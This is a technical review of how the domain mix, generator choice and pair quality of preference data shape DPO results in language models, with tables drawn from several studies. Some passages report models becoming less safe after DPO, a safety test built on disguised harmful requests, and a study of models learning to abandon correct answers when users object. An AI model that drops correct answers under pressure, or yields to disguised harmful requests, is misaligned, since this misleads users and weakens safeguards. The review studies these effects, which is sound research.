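| Summaries, Llama | Both | 61.6 | 87.7 | 57.3 | 68.5 |
| Summaries, OLMo | Reddit | 43.1 | 40.7 | 39.0 | 41.7 |
| Summaries, OLMo | Both | 41.5 | 87.8 | 40.4 | 66.9 |
| Questions, Llama | Engineering | 60.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 | 61.5 |
| Questions, Llama | Both | 59.1 | 59.4 | 60.7 | 58.8 |
| Questions, OLMo | Engineering | 61.3 | 60.3 | 64.4 | 57.5 |
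| Questions, OLMo | Both | 62.3 | 59.1 | 66.2 | 57.4 |

Karouzos and colleagues judge transfer by the gap between the two domains after training, which leads to different conclusions than comparing each domain before and after training. They say that DPO fails to transfer on summaries, where the gap between Reddit and news reached 31.8 points for Llama. But the win rate on news had risen by 22 points, so news improved, though less than Reddit.

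On questions, they find little sensitivity to domain because the gaps are close to zero, but a gap measured only at the end of training doesn't show whether DPO made a domain worse. OLMo's win rate on cooking fell by 7 to 9 points after DPO on engineering pairs, while its win rate on engineering fell by only 1 to 3. After SFT on engineering alone, DPO brought cooking back down to about its win rate before any fine-tuning (57.3).

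The gap also makes GRPO, an alternative to DPO, look better than it is. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes new responses during training and a reward model scores them. On summaries with Llama, its win rates on Reddit and news differed by only 3.8 points, because it did much worse than DPO on Reddit, at 62.6 against 89.9. On news, the two methods were almost the same, at 58.8 for GRPO and 58.1 for DPO.

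These win rates may understate the damage. Models trained on engineering tended to answer cooking questions like engineers, treating a roast turkey as a problem of heat and fat. When Karouzos and colleagues prompted the judge to penalise answers that didn't suit a cooking forum, Llama's win rate after DPO fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. The same change lowered the model's win rate before DPO by 3 points, so most of the mismatch didn't come from the preference pairs.

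Individual results should be read cautiously because the study does not report how much scores vary between training runs. OLMo's scores are especially erratic. Training on the same Reddit preference pairs slightly lowered its Reddit win rate after one kind of SFT and more than doubled it after another.

### What helped the domain without pairs

Adding news examples to SFT was the simplest remedy. For Llama, it raised the win rate on news after DPO from 58.1 to 68.5. SFT on news alone didn't help (56.8), but SFT on news followed by SFT on Reddit raised the win rate to 65.6. The order also mattered in tests without DPO, where the win rate on news was 56.4 with news first and 35.2 with Reddit first.

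Artificial preference pairs from the news domain helped more. Karouzos and colleagues had a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, write news summaries, then marked these as chosen and the original human summaries as rejected. SFT on the new summaries followed by preference training on the pairs gave a win rate of 78.5 on news. To separate the effect of the domain from that of better writing, they also had the large model summarise Reddit posts. Training on those summaries gave 62.9 on news, so about 5 of the 20 extra points came from the stronger writer and 15 from using news. With a tenth of the artificial data, the win rate was still 77.1.

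There are reasons to discount the gain. The training pairs taught the model to prefer the large model's summaries to human ones, and the test then compared the trained model's summaries with human ones. The preference stage may also have been unnecessary, because SFT on the large model's summaries had already reached 83.4 and DPO lowered this by 5 points. The summaries also became repetitive, with about 10% following a stock pattern that began "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human summaries.

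In the safety task, DPO on artificial pairs sometimes made a model much less safe. After SFT on the large model's responses to prompts about violence, OLMo scored 99.8% for safety on cybercrime and 95.6% on violence. DPO on pairs from the violence domain then cut these scores to 74.5% and 63.1%. The score fell more on violence, even though all the pairs came from that domain. Two other preference methods, KTO and ORPO, kept both scores above 95% with the same data, and Llama's scores stayed above 95% even with DPO. Razin and colleagues found that training a model to prefer one refusal to another makes it refuse less, which could explain OLMo's drop if many of the original responses were also refusals.

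## Does a domain improve when it gets a larger share of the pairs?

Giving a domain a larger share of the preference pairs sometimes improves it. In one study, training on code alone raised coding scores in all eight models, though one of them lost ten points on school science questions. But a domain's share is a poor guide to its score. When the developers of Olmo 3 removed the mathematics prompts from a preference mixture, their model improved as much in mathematics as it had with those prompts included.

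### Training on code alone

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public preference data sets. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same SFT examples, then ran DPO on a fresh copy of each model for every data set, using the same settings. One of the data sets, Code-Preference-Pairs, has more than 55,000 pairs, all about code. In each pair, the chosen response is a working program with explanatory comments, and the rejected response is a version with deliberately added bugs.

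| Benchmark | Skill | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 57.9 | 70.7 | 72.7 | 84.5 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.1 | 15.1 | 36.2 | 36.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 46.8 | 56.2 | 51.6 | 52.1 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 72.5 | 69.9 | 68.1 | 71.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 55.0 | 45.1 | 59.2 | 59.6 |
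| HellaSwag | Continuing everyday descriptions | 60.4 | 53.4 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a word refers to | 76.4 | 69.9 | 73.2 | 70.5 |

Llama lost between 6 and 10 points on each of the last three tests, yet its average over all 14 benchmarks rose from 50.09 to 50.16. Qwen gained almost as much on code and lost no more than 2.7 points on any benchmark.

Both models were trained on the same SFT examples and preference pairs, so data composition alone can't determine which domains get worse. Qwen also didn't avoid the decline by learning less from the pairs. The difference must come from the models, perhaps from how much code and everyday language depend on the same parameters, or from how much the same learning rate changes each model. Djuhera and colleagues don't report margins or response probabilities from these runs, which might have helped distinguish between these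 explanations.

They repeated the experiment on six more models, with settings taken from each model's own developers. WinoGrande fell in all eight models, by 1.2 to 6.5 points. ARC-Challenge fell in six and HellaSwag in five. Apertus 8B behaved much like Llama, losing 5 or 6 points on each of the three tests, while OLMo 2 1B gained slightly on two of them, so the damage doesn't simply depend on a model's size. Scores on IFEval went both ways, from a loss of 7.8 points to a gain of 3.0. (WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests, and evaluation software usually marks them by checking which option the model finds most probable. They can therefore register shifts in probability that a written answer would hide.)

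A much smaller share of code produced most of the benefit. TuluDPO, a general data set of 272,898 pairs, is about 12% code. It raised HumanEval by 9.3 points for Llama and 7.8 for Qwen, which is 73% and 66% of the gains from the code-only data. Llama's scores on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag also rose, by 3.0 and 4.4 points. The code-only data led to about six more correct programs out of HumanEval's 164 than TuluDPO did, but it made Llama much worse in other domains. The two data sets contain different code pairs, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of share.

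### Share, count and quality

The other data sets vary more in mathematics. Djuhera and colleagues used a language model to sort every prompt into one of 12 categories, which gives each data set's share of mathematics. The pair counts below multiply that share by the size of the data set. (ORPO here is a data set named after a training method, but these runs trained on it with DPO.)

| Data set | All pairs | Maths share | Maths pairs, roughly | MATH: Llama | MATH: Qwen | GSM8K: Llama | GSM8K: Qwen |
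|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | – | 12.1 | 36.2 | 76.2 | 71.3 |
| TuluDPO | 272,898 | 16.7% | 45,600 | 22.7 | 43.1 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| ORPO | 44,218 | 28.9% | 12,800 | 20.4 | 41.9 | 82.0 | 77.3 |
| UltraFeedback | about 60,000 | 3.6% | 2,200 | 18.8 | 39.2 | 78.5 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer | 10,681 | 3.3% | 350 | 14.9 | 37.7 | 76.9 | 71.9 |

For both models, MATH scores rise with the number of mathematics pairs in the data set, while scores on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, rise with the share of mathematics pairs. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the absolute number may matter more, because TuluDPO does better on mathematics despite a smaller share, but it does better only on MATH. The GSM8K differences between TuluDPO and ORPO are also small. They are 2.5 and 0.5 points, and the standard error of such a difference is roughly 1.5 points with about 1,300 questions.

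No comparison of these data sets could separate the effect of a domain's share from the effect of its number of pairs. A domain with share s in a data set of N pairs has sN pairs, and N also determines how long a single pass of training lasts. At 128 pairs per update, one pass takes about 2,130 updates on TuluDPO and about 345 on ORPO. The two runs therefore differ in the share of mathematics, the number of mathematics pairs and the amount of training on everything else.

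Some of the improvement in mathematics doesn't come from mathematics pairs. Code-Preference-Pairs has none, but training on it still raised Llama's MATH score by 3 points. UltraFeedback, with only about 2,200 mathematics pairs, raised it by 6.7 points.

Differences in pair quality also affect the comparison. Djuhera and colleagues scored both responses in every pair with a separate reward model. In the four general data sets, its scores matched the recorded preference in only 70–80% of pairs. The reward model makes mistakes too, but if even half of the mismatches are labelling errors, at least 10% of the pairs train the model to prefer the worse response. A data set with a smaller share of mathematics could easily improve mathematics more because its mathematics pairs are better.

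Researchers disagree about which kind of quality matters most. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that results depend mainly on how good the chosen responses are, and much less on the rejected ones. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) found that correctly identifying the better response in each pair matters more than the quality of the responses. Either way, testing the effect of a domain's share requires holding quality fixed, which comparisons between public data sets don't do.

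Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train a 13-billion-parameter model on each of 14 data sets separately. PRM800k, which has about 7,000 pairs on mathematics, raised the model's reasoning score (an average of GSM8K and a set of varied puzzles) from 47.8 to 49.7. UltraFeedback, a general data set nearly nine times as large, raised it to 50.9. About 34,000 pairs from the Chatbot Arena website, where volunteers vote between two answers, improved instruction following from 44.2 to 50.7 but cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suspect the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. If so, giving such conversations a larger share would make a model less safe, even if many were about safety.

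### Changing one domain at a time

*Olmo 3* describes a more controlled experiment that the Olmo team ran while developing the Instruct models, which answer without first writing out their reasoning. The team started from a base mixture of 100,000 prompts drawn at random from a large pool. Each prompt had a nearly equal chance of selection, so bigger sources supplied more pairs, except that the team capped WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, at 35%. In some runs, the team removed one domain at a time from the base mixture. In others, it combined 50,000 prompts from the base mixture with 50,000 from a single domain.

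| Preference data | MATH | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 56.2 | 70.0 | 13.8 | 82.1 | 29.8 | 50.1 |
| Base mixture | 67.3 | 68.5 | 17.0 | 79.3 | 45.4 | 54.3 |
| Without code | 67.9 | 65.9 | 17.7 | 75.8 | 40.6 | 53.6 |
| Without mathematics | 67.2 | 67.0 | 20.4 | 77.3 | 42.9 | 54.4 |
| Without science | 67.0 | 60.0 | 19.8 | 76.3 | 39.6 | 52.8 |
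| Without chat | 67.6 | 59.3 | 21.2 | 76.3 | 39.3 | 53.1 |
| Without instruction following | 66.3 | 48.3 | 18.7 | 75.2 | 34.8 | 50.3 |
| Without safety | 67.3 | 51.0 | 18.1 | 74.7 | 35.4 | 51.0 |
| Without miscellaneous prompts | 65.3 | 38.6 | 14.9 | 74.1 | 31.2 | 48.3 |
| Half base, half code | 65.9 | 51.7 | 18.0 | 76.0 | 36.3 | 51.1 |
| Half base, half mathematics | 66.4 | 66.7 | 17.5 | 78.4 | 42.6 | 53.3 |
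| Half base, half chat | 65.7 | 68.3 | 15.6 | 76.9 | 44.7 | 53.0 |

DPO raised the MATH score by about 11 points whether the mixture contained the usual amount of mathematics or none, and by slightly less when mathematics made up at least half of the mixture. The model could therefore learn what improved its mathematics from prompts about other subjects.

When the team added code prompts, the score on HumanEval+ (a stricter version of HumanEval) fell from 68.5 to 51.7. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, which gives a 95% interval of about 10 points either side of that fall, so the choice of test questions alone probably doesn't explain it. But the score on LiveCodeBench, another coding test, rose from 17.0 to 18.0 in the same run, so the extra pairs can't simply have made the model worse at programming.

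HumanEval+ may have measured something besides coding in these experiments. The 11 DPO runs rank in the same order on HumanEval+ as on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model rates answers to general requests. If the two tests were unrelated, the chance of a perfect match would be about one in 40 million. Some property of the models must have moved both scores, and it probably wasn't programming skill, since LiveCodeBench doesn't follow the same order. It may plausibly be response length or formatting, because a program that the scorer can't extract from a long answer counts as a failure. This is a guess, since *Olmo 3* doesn't report response lengths for these runs.

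A fixed budget also makes the run with added code harder to interpret, because adding 50,000 code prompts means dropping half of everything else. The loss of those prompts doesn't seem to explain the drop in HumanEval+, because the other two half-and-half runs also halved the rest of the base mixture, and the score fell by less than 2 points in both. However, removing all the instruction-following prompts or all the safety prompts hurt HumanEval+ about as much as adding code did.

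Instruction following got worse in every run, with IFEval falling from 82.1 before DPO to between 74.1 and 79.3 after it. Removing the instruction-following prompts lowered the score by 4.1 points compared with the base mixture, but removing safety or miscellaneous prompts lowered it more. All these figures appear to come from one training run per mixture, so small differences between mixtures mean little.

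The same team's SFT experiments followed the expected pattern much more closely. The team trained an OLMo 2 model on a base mixture of 100,000 examples, then added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time. Mathematics examples raised MATH from 6.6 to 14.2, instruction-following examples raised IFEval from 61.7 to 74.1, and WildChat conversations raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.8 to 19.2. Even code examples raised the coding score, from 23.2 to 26.8. The designs aren't identical, since the SFT runs added data without removing any, but the difference in results makes sense. An SFT example about mathematics gives the model a solution to copy, whereas the difference between the two responses in a preference pair may have little to do with the subject of the prompt. The Olmo team gives much the same explanation.

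### From experiments to a final mixture

The Olmo team used these results to design nine mixtures by hand and kept the one that performed best. *Olmo 3* reports that the hand-made mixtures beat random sampling but gives no scores for the nine. The final set has 259,922 prompts, spread fairly evenly across domains. Code and precise instruction following make up about 16% each, science 13%, chat 12%, and mathematics and safety about 10% each.

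The gains did not follow these shares. In the 7B model, DPO raised the MATH score from 65.1 to 79.6. Code had a larger share than mathematics, but HumanEval+ rose only from 69.8 to 72.9, and LiveCodeBench fell from 20.0 to 18.8. In the 32B model, LiveCodeBench rose from 35.4 to 49.6. As with Llama and Qwen, the outcome for a domain depended heavily on the model.

A domain can get worse even with a reasonable share of the pairs. On one safety test, which used harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, the 32B model gave the safe response 83.5% of the time before DPO and 51.5% afterward. It also answered more of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, rising from 86.9% to 99.6%, so part of the change was a welcome drop in needless refusals. The chosen responses may have taught the model to refuse less, since many came from Qwen3 32B, which gave the safe response to only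 25.7% of the same harmful requests. More safety pairs of that kind might have lowered the score further.

Domains also benefit from different amounts of training. When the Olmo team varied the size of the data set, scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, and more data sometimes lowered them. Scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, had not levelled off by then. A single run stops at the same point for every domain, so some domains may already be getting worse while others could still improve. Changing the shares can't fully solve this if a domain improves mostly from training on other domains' pairs, as MATH does. The team therefore tuned the total number of pairs along with the learning rate.

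Earlier projects also had mixed results with targeted data. The Tülu 3 project (2024), which produced TuluDPO, tried adding synthetic preference pairs aimed at instruction following, mathematics and code. Only the instruction-following pairs improved their target skill, and the project left the other two sets out of its final mixture. Ivison and colleagues chose prompts that resembled the test questions for training with PPO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO. This helped when mathematics was the only goal, but had little or no effect on overall performance. Those prompts came without chosen and rejected responses, so the result is only indirect evidence about DPO.

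*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of Japanese models for which the developers still drew most DPO prompts at random from the SFT data, adding one source devoted to safety. They then kept only prompts whose best and worst responses received clearly different scores from a judge model. A filter like this can unintentionally change the balance of domains. If the model's answers to casual questions are all about equally good, the filter will remove most of those prompts, however many were sampled.

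### UltraMix and the case for balance

Djuhera and colleagues went on to build their own mixture, UltraMix, which beat TuluDPO with 30% fewer pairs. They selected pairs by category as well as by quality, so it might look like evidence that balance helps. The recipe was as follows:

1. From all five data sets, keep pairs whose prompt is clear and not trivially easy, and whose chosen response gets a higher score from the reward model than the rejected one.
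2. Within each data set, drop the quarter of the remaining pairs whose chosen responses score lowest. For Code-Preference-Pairs, keep only the top fifth, so that code doesn't take over.
3. Remove duplicate prompts. This left about 170,000 pairs.
4. Add 17,000 pairs to strengthen mathematics and code, again keeping only those that the reward model ranks the same way as the data set.
5. Add 3,000 pairs on information seeking and reasoning, accepting slightly less clear prompts if the chosen response scores well.

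About 81% of the final 190,000 pairs come from TuluDPO, so UltraMix is largely a cleaned-up version of it. The shares of most categories changed only moderately. Mathematics went from 16.7% to 19.0% and information seeking from 38.3% to 32.7%, while code grew the most, from 12.4% to 20.7%. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. A table in the main text gives very different ones, including 5.3% mathematics for TuluDPO, and the two can't both be right.)

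In a separate experiment, the researchers removed from TuluDPO only the pairs in which the reward model scored the rejected response above the chosen one. Comparing that version with the other two shows how much of UltraMix's advantage can be achieved without deliberate balancing.

| Benchmark | Llama: TuluDPO | Llama: misordered pairs removed | Llama: UltraMix | Qwen: TuluDPO | Qwen: misordered pairs removed | Qwen: UltraMix |
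|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.8 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 54.5 | 55.3 | 58.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 40.5 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 51.8 |
| IFEval | 80.4 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 79.9 |
| GSM8K | 79.5 | 80.7 | 82.5 | 76.8 | 77.7 | 82.7 |
| MATH | 22.7 | 22.8 | 23.6 | 43.1 | 49.4 | 49.6 |
| HumanEval | 67.2 | 68.8 | 69.1 | 80.5 | 80.9 | 82.3 |
| Average of 14 | 54.0 | 54.9 | 56.0 | 59.6 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

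UltraMix also left neither model worse than before DPO on any of the 14 benchmarks. TuluDPO lowered both models' scores by 0.2 to 1.3 points on WinoGrande and on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories.

Removing misordered pairs accounts for 47% of UltraMix's average advantage over TuluDPO for Llama and 37% for Qwen. The proportion varies widely between domains. For Qwen, removing these pairs explains nearly all of the 6.4-point gain on MATH but only 0.9 of the 5.9 points on GSM8K. Other parts of the recipe must have produced the rest. Rebalancing is one possibility, but so are better prompts, higher-scoring chosen responses and new pairs from the other data sets.

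The number of mathematics pairs doesn't explain the gains. UltraMix has about 36,000 and TuluDPO has 45,600, yet both models did better on MATH and GSM8K with UltraMix. This is some evidence against the suggestion that mathematics depends mainly on the absolute number of pairs.

Two further ablations make the role of balance less clear. When Djuhera and colleagues filtered for prompt quality and category but left the misordered pairs in, the averages were 52.9 for Llama and 58.8 for Qwen, both below TuluDPO's. Filtering by category was therefore not enough to produce the improvement. When they filtered all five data sets by the reward model alone, the averages were lower still, at 51.7 and 57.8. The same kind of filter had helped when they applied it only to TuluDPO, so the other four data sets must have brought in something harmful, which could have been an unhelpful balance of domains or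 just worse pairs.

The last two steps of the recipe come closest to a direct test, because they adjust the categories of a mixture that is already clean. Adding the 17,000 pairs raised the average by 1.2 points for Llama and 1.1 for Qwen. But judging by the category shares, only about 7,000 of those pairs were about mathematics or code, so this step was less targeted at those domains than it sounds.

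Adding the last 3,000 pairs raised the average in all eight models, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. By chance alone, that would happen once in 256 trials. Djuhera and colleagues credit the extra practice in following instructions, which they think helps with many other tasks. That would be a large effect for 1.6% of the data, and the step may have changed more than they describe. The paper's breakdown by source shows about 11,700 more TuluDPO pairs and about 8,800 fewer UltraFeedback pairs. The two data sets share many prompts, often with different responses, so removing duplicates again could have replaced thousands of UltraFeedback pairs with TuluDPO pairs.

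A cleaner test would compare two equal-sized samples from the same filtered pool, one with TuluDPO's category shares and one with UltraMix's. Djuhera and colleagues didn't run this test, so their results are good evidence that careful selection helps but can't show how much of the benefit came from the balance of categories.

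## Why do equal numbers of pairs not teach domains equally?

DPO trains a model on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, so the model can learn very different things from two domains with equal numbers of pairs. For example, if a developer uses 10,000 pairs each for chat and mathematics, but the chosen chat responses are mainly just longer than the rejected ones, the model can get better at mathematics but only wordier in chat.

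### Learning from the difference

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a deliberately trivial contrast, the number of bold headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 headings per response before training. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, because the model copied its examples. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it from 5.9 to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three headings in both responses hardly changed it (6.1).

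Their delta learning hypothesis extends this to quality. A model can improve by training on pairs of responses that are both worse than its own, provided that the chosen one is better than the rejected one, because it learns from the gap, or delta, between them. To test this, they took the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and the prompts from its preference data. One small model wrote all the chosen responses and an even smaller one wrote all the rejected ones.

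| Preference data | MATH | HumanEval | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 31.2 | 86.2 | 71.3 | 12.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 39.9 | 83.7 | 72.5 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 40.9 | 84.7 | 75.0 | 24.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 42.6 | 84.4 | 78.6 | 36.1 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 42.6 | 84.7 | 80.4 | 32.8 | 63.0 |

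The best of the data sets with responses from smaller models matched the original, for which much larger models had written the responses and GPT-4o had ranked them. All the data sets used the same prompts, so each domain's share stayed the same. Yet the gain on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, ranged from 3.6 to 23.9 points depending on which model wrote the responses, while the gain on MATH stayed between 8.7 and 11.4 points. Scores on HumanEval, a coding test, fell slightly every time.

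Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, with GPT-4o rating the responses from 1 to 5. The average benchmark score rose with the rating gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Two pairings made the model worse than it was before DPO, both with the 72B model's responses as chosen and the 32B or 14B model's as rejected. In those runs, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that when even the rejected responses are far better than the model's own, DPO trains the model away from good behaviour.

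These gaps are averages over all prompts. Two models might differ by a full point on mathematics and hardly at all on small talk, in which case the same number of pairs from each domain would teach very different amounts.

### Some contrasts take hold sooner

Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, used DPO to teach Llama 2 7B various personas. For each persona, the model learned to answer "Yes" to 500 statements that fitted it and "No" to 500 that didn't. Although the data sets were the same size, the loss fell much faster for personas whose fitting and unfitting statements lay far apart in the model's hidden embeddings.

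For several behaviours trained together in equal amounts, they show that the first update is proportional to

$$\bar b = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i$$

where m is the number of behaviours and b_i is the average embedding of behaviour i's fitting statements minus the average for its unfitting ones. The step improves behaviour i in proportion to the inner product of b̄ and b_i.

Equal amounts of data can therefore make one behaviour worse. Suppose b₁ is (4, 0) and b₂ is (−1, 1). Then b̄ is (1.5, 0.5), and the inner products are 6 for the first behaviour and −1 for the second. The second avoids a loss only if it supplies more than two thirds of the data. The first still improves at that ratio, so here an unequal split is the fairer one. (The result covers only the first step, for one-word answers and a model whose last layer alone is in training.)

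### When a surface habit predicts the label

Responses from small and large models differ in formatting as well as quality. Suppose the model writing the chosen responses puts a marker, such as a box around the final answer, in 90% of its mathematics responses, and the model writing the rejected ones does so in 30%. Only the chosen response has the marker in 63% of pairs (0.9 × 0.7), so someone who always picks the response with the marker gets these right. In another 34%, both responses have it or neither does, and guessing at random gets half of these right, which adds 17 percentage points. Overall, they identify the chosen response in 80% of pairs.

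The formula from Curci and colleagues given earlier, ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|, gives the same figure when p_c and p_r are the two generating models' rates. The formula doesn't depend on their assumption that the two models use the feature independently. If both models tend to use it on the same prompts, ties become more common but the accuracy stays the same.

The formula also holds within each domain, with that domain's own rates. Suppose the habit runs the other way in code:

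| Prompts | Chosen with marker | Rejected with marker | Gap | Accuracy of the best single guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90% | 30% | +0.60 | 80% |
| Code | 10% | 70% | −0.60 | 80% |
| Half mathematics, half code | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 75% mathematics, 25% code | 70% | 40% | +0.30 | 65% |

With equal shares, the two gaps cancel in the pooled data, as they did in the earlier example of bulleted lists. When mathematics makes up 75% of the pairs, the rule "the response with the marker is better" holds for 65% of all pairs, but for 80% of mathematics pairs and only 20% of code pairs. A model that learned this rule first would add markers to its programs, against the preferences in its code pairs. Changing the shares therefore changes which shortcut is easiest to learn, but the gap within each domain stays at 0.60.

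Using more generators can shrink the gap. If many models write responses and a judge ranks them, a model that uses the marker often will sometimes supply the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one. The average gap over all pairs is then what matters, and it won't reach zero if better models use the marker more, just as they often write longer responses.

### The same prompts with different generators

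Curci and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. Besides the small Olmo 2 model described earlier, they trained six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 batches of 128 pairs. In one data set, a judge ranked responses from many models. In the other, Qwen3 4B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one. The changes below are averages over the six models, calculated from the published scores.

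| Benchmark | Skill | Many models and a judge | One fixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | +8.8 | 0.0 |
| MBPP | Writing short programs | −0.3 | −3.6 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | +1.6 | −1.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | +1.6 | +0.2 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | +1.8 | +1.2 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding misconceptions | +1.3 | +0.9 |
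| Average | | +2.2 | −0.4 |

Switching generators lowered scores by almost 9 points in instruction following and about 3 in coding, but by less than 1 in mathematics. The learning rate may explain some of the coding losses, which reached 9.3 points on MBPP for one model. Curci and colleagues found that rates suited to the original data were often too high for the fixed pair, and they tried lower rates only in later runs.

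Those later runs included four more generator pairs from the Qwen3, Olmo 2 and Gemma 2 families. Over all five pairs, the average gain for each of four trained models was between 0.1 and 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 to 3.8 on the original many-model data. The exception was Mistral 7B, which gained slightly more from the Gemma pair (0.8) than from the original data (0.5).

Length made the chosen response easy to identify in some pairs. The chosen response was longer in 82% of the Qwen3 4B pairs and 87% of the Gemma pairs, but in fewer than half of the Olmo 2 pairs, which also gave poor results. Formatting may have played the same role there. Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on 11 formatting features of school mathematics answers from an Olmo 2 generator pair. It scored a chosen answer higher than a rejected one about 83% of the time, and 100% of the time for another generator pair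 picked as an extreme case. They didn't remove these features and retrain, so the evidence linking formatting to the benchmark scores is indirect.

Instead they added generators, using nine models sorted into three tiers by benchmark scores. The higher-tier response in each pair was always the chosen one. Compared with the fixed pairs, the average gain over four trained models rose from 0.4 to 1.0 points. All of the improvement was in instruction following, where the gain rose from 1.5 to 6.6 points. The average gain on the other six benchmarks fell from 0.2 to 0.1. Generator diversity may not explain all of the improvement in instruction following, because IFEval was one of the three tests used to sort the generators, and the new tiers probably differed more in that skill than the old pairs had.

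These experiments kept the prompts fixed, so none of them varied the domain shares. They show that the source of the responses can change a domain's result even when its share stays the same, but not how much a different share would have helped.

Fixed pairs worked much better for Geng and colleagues than for Curci and colleagues. On the 7B version of Olmo 2, Geng and colleagues' Qwen 2.5 pairs gave an average score 0.2 points higher than Olmo 2's own preference data. On the 1B version, Curci and colleagues found fixed pairs almost 5 points worse than the original data. The reason for this difference is also unclear, because the student's size, the generators and the prompts all differed, and nobody has changed them one at a time.

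### Contrasts that matter for safety

The best source of responses can also depend on the domain. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen et al., 2025) compares several ways of building preference pairs from 10,000 general prompts and, separately, from 10,000 safety prompts. The method changed each model's average on general benchmarks by no more than two points, but it had a much larger effect on safety. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote both responses and a reward model ranked them, 16% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded. That rate was 30% when the pairs were the best and worst responses from a pool of 11 models, and 56% when GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and Llama wrote every rejected one.

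Wang and colleagues present this as a warning against using several models, which seems to contradict Curci and colleagues. But in all six models they trained, the fixed pairings of two different authors did worst, the pool came next and a single author did best. This order is consistent with the formula, because two responses by the same model share its habits. It is hard to identify which habit is responsible, however. Matching the responses' lengths, cleaning up their formatting and matching their relevance to the prompt all failed to make one of the fixed-author data sets safer. The cause may also be that these pairs always reject the model's own response, even when it is safe.

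Some contrasts between chosen and rejected responses don't show up in individual pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs included a user correcting a fact, and none of those rewarded giving in. But half of the data came from a fixed pair of models, and the model that wrote the chosen responses gave in 22.5 times as often as the one that wrote the rejected responses.

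Training on the fixed-pair half alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping its chosen and rejected labels reduced the rate to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of generators, the log of the ratio between the two generators' rates explained about three quarters of the variation among the trained models. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect, so Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole data set. A developer trying to balance the data by counting pairs about sycophancy would have found almost none.

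### How good must the chosen response be?

The quality of the chosen response still matters under the delta learning hypothesis. Geng and colleagues found that gains were smaller when a model much weaker than the student wrote the chosen response, but that quality above the student's own level added little. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* starts from the same Tülu 3 model and attributes a much larger role to quality. Its experiments used a reward model to sort responses, so that the quality of the chosen response and the gap between it and the rejected one could vary separately.

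With the gap held at about 3.5 on the reward model's scale, better chosen responses raised AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3 to 33.0, IFEval from 73.8 to 76.9 and GSM8K from 80.5 to 81.2. With identical chosen responses, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised AlpacaEval 2 by only 1.4 points and IFEval by 0.4, and lowered GSM8K by 0.1. The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If the benefit of a wider gap levels off, as Geng and colleagues found, these gaps may all have been wide enough already. Quality also affects chat most, and chat is only one of the 11 benchmarks in their average.

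Poor chosen responses can make one domain worse while others improve. One experiment used 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations, and always used the worst available response as the rejected one. Training with low-quality chosen responses lowered the IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5, while GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2 scores rose. Using the best responses as chosen reduced the IFEval loss from 7.8 points to 2.0, but it also widened the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses.

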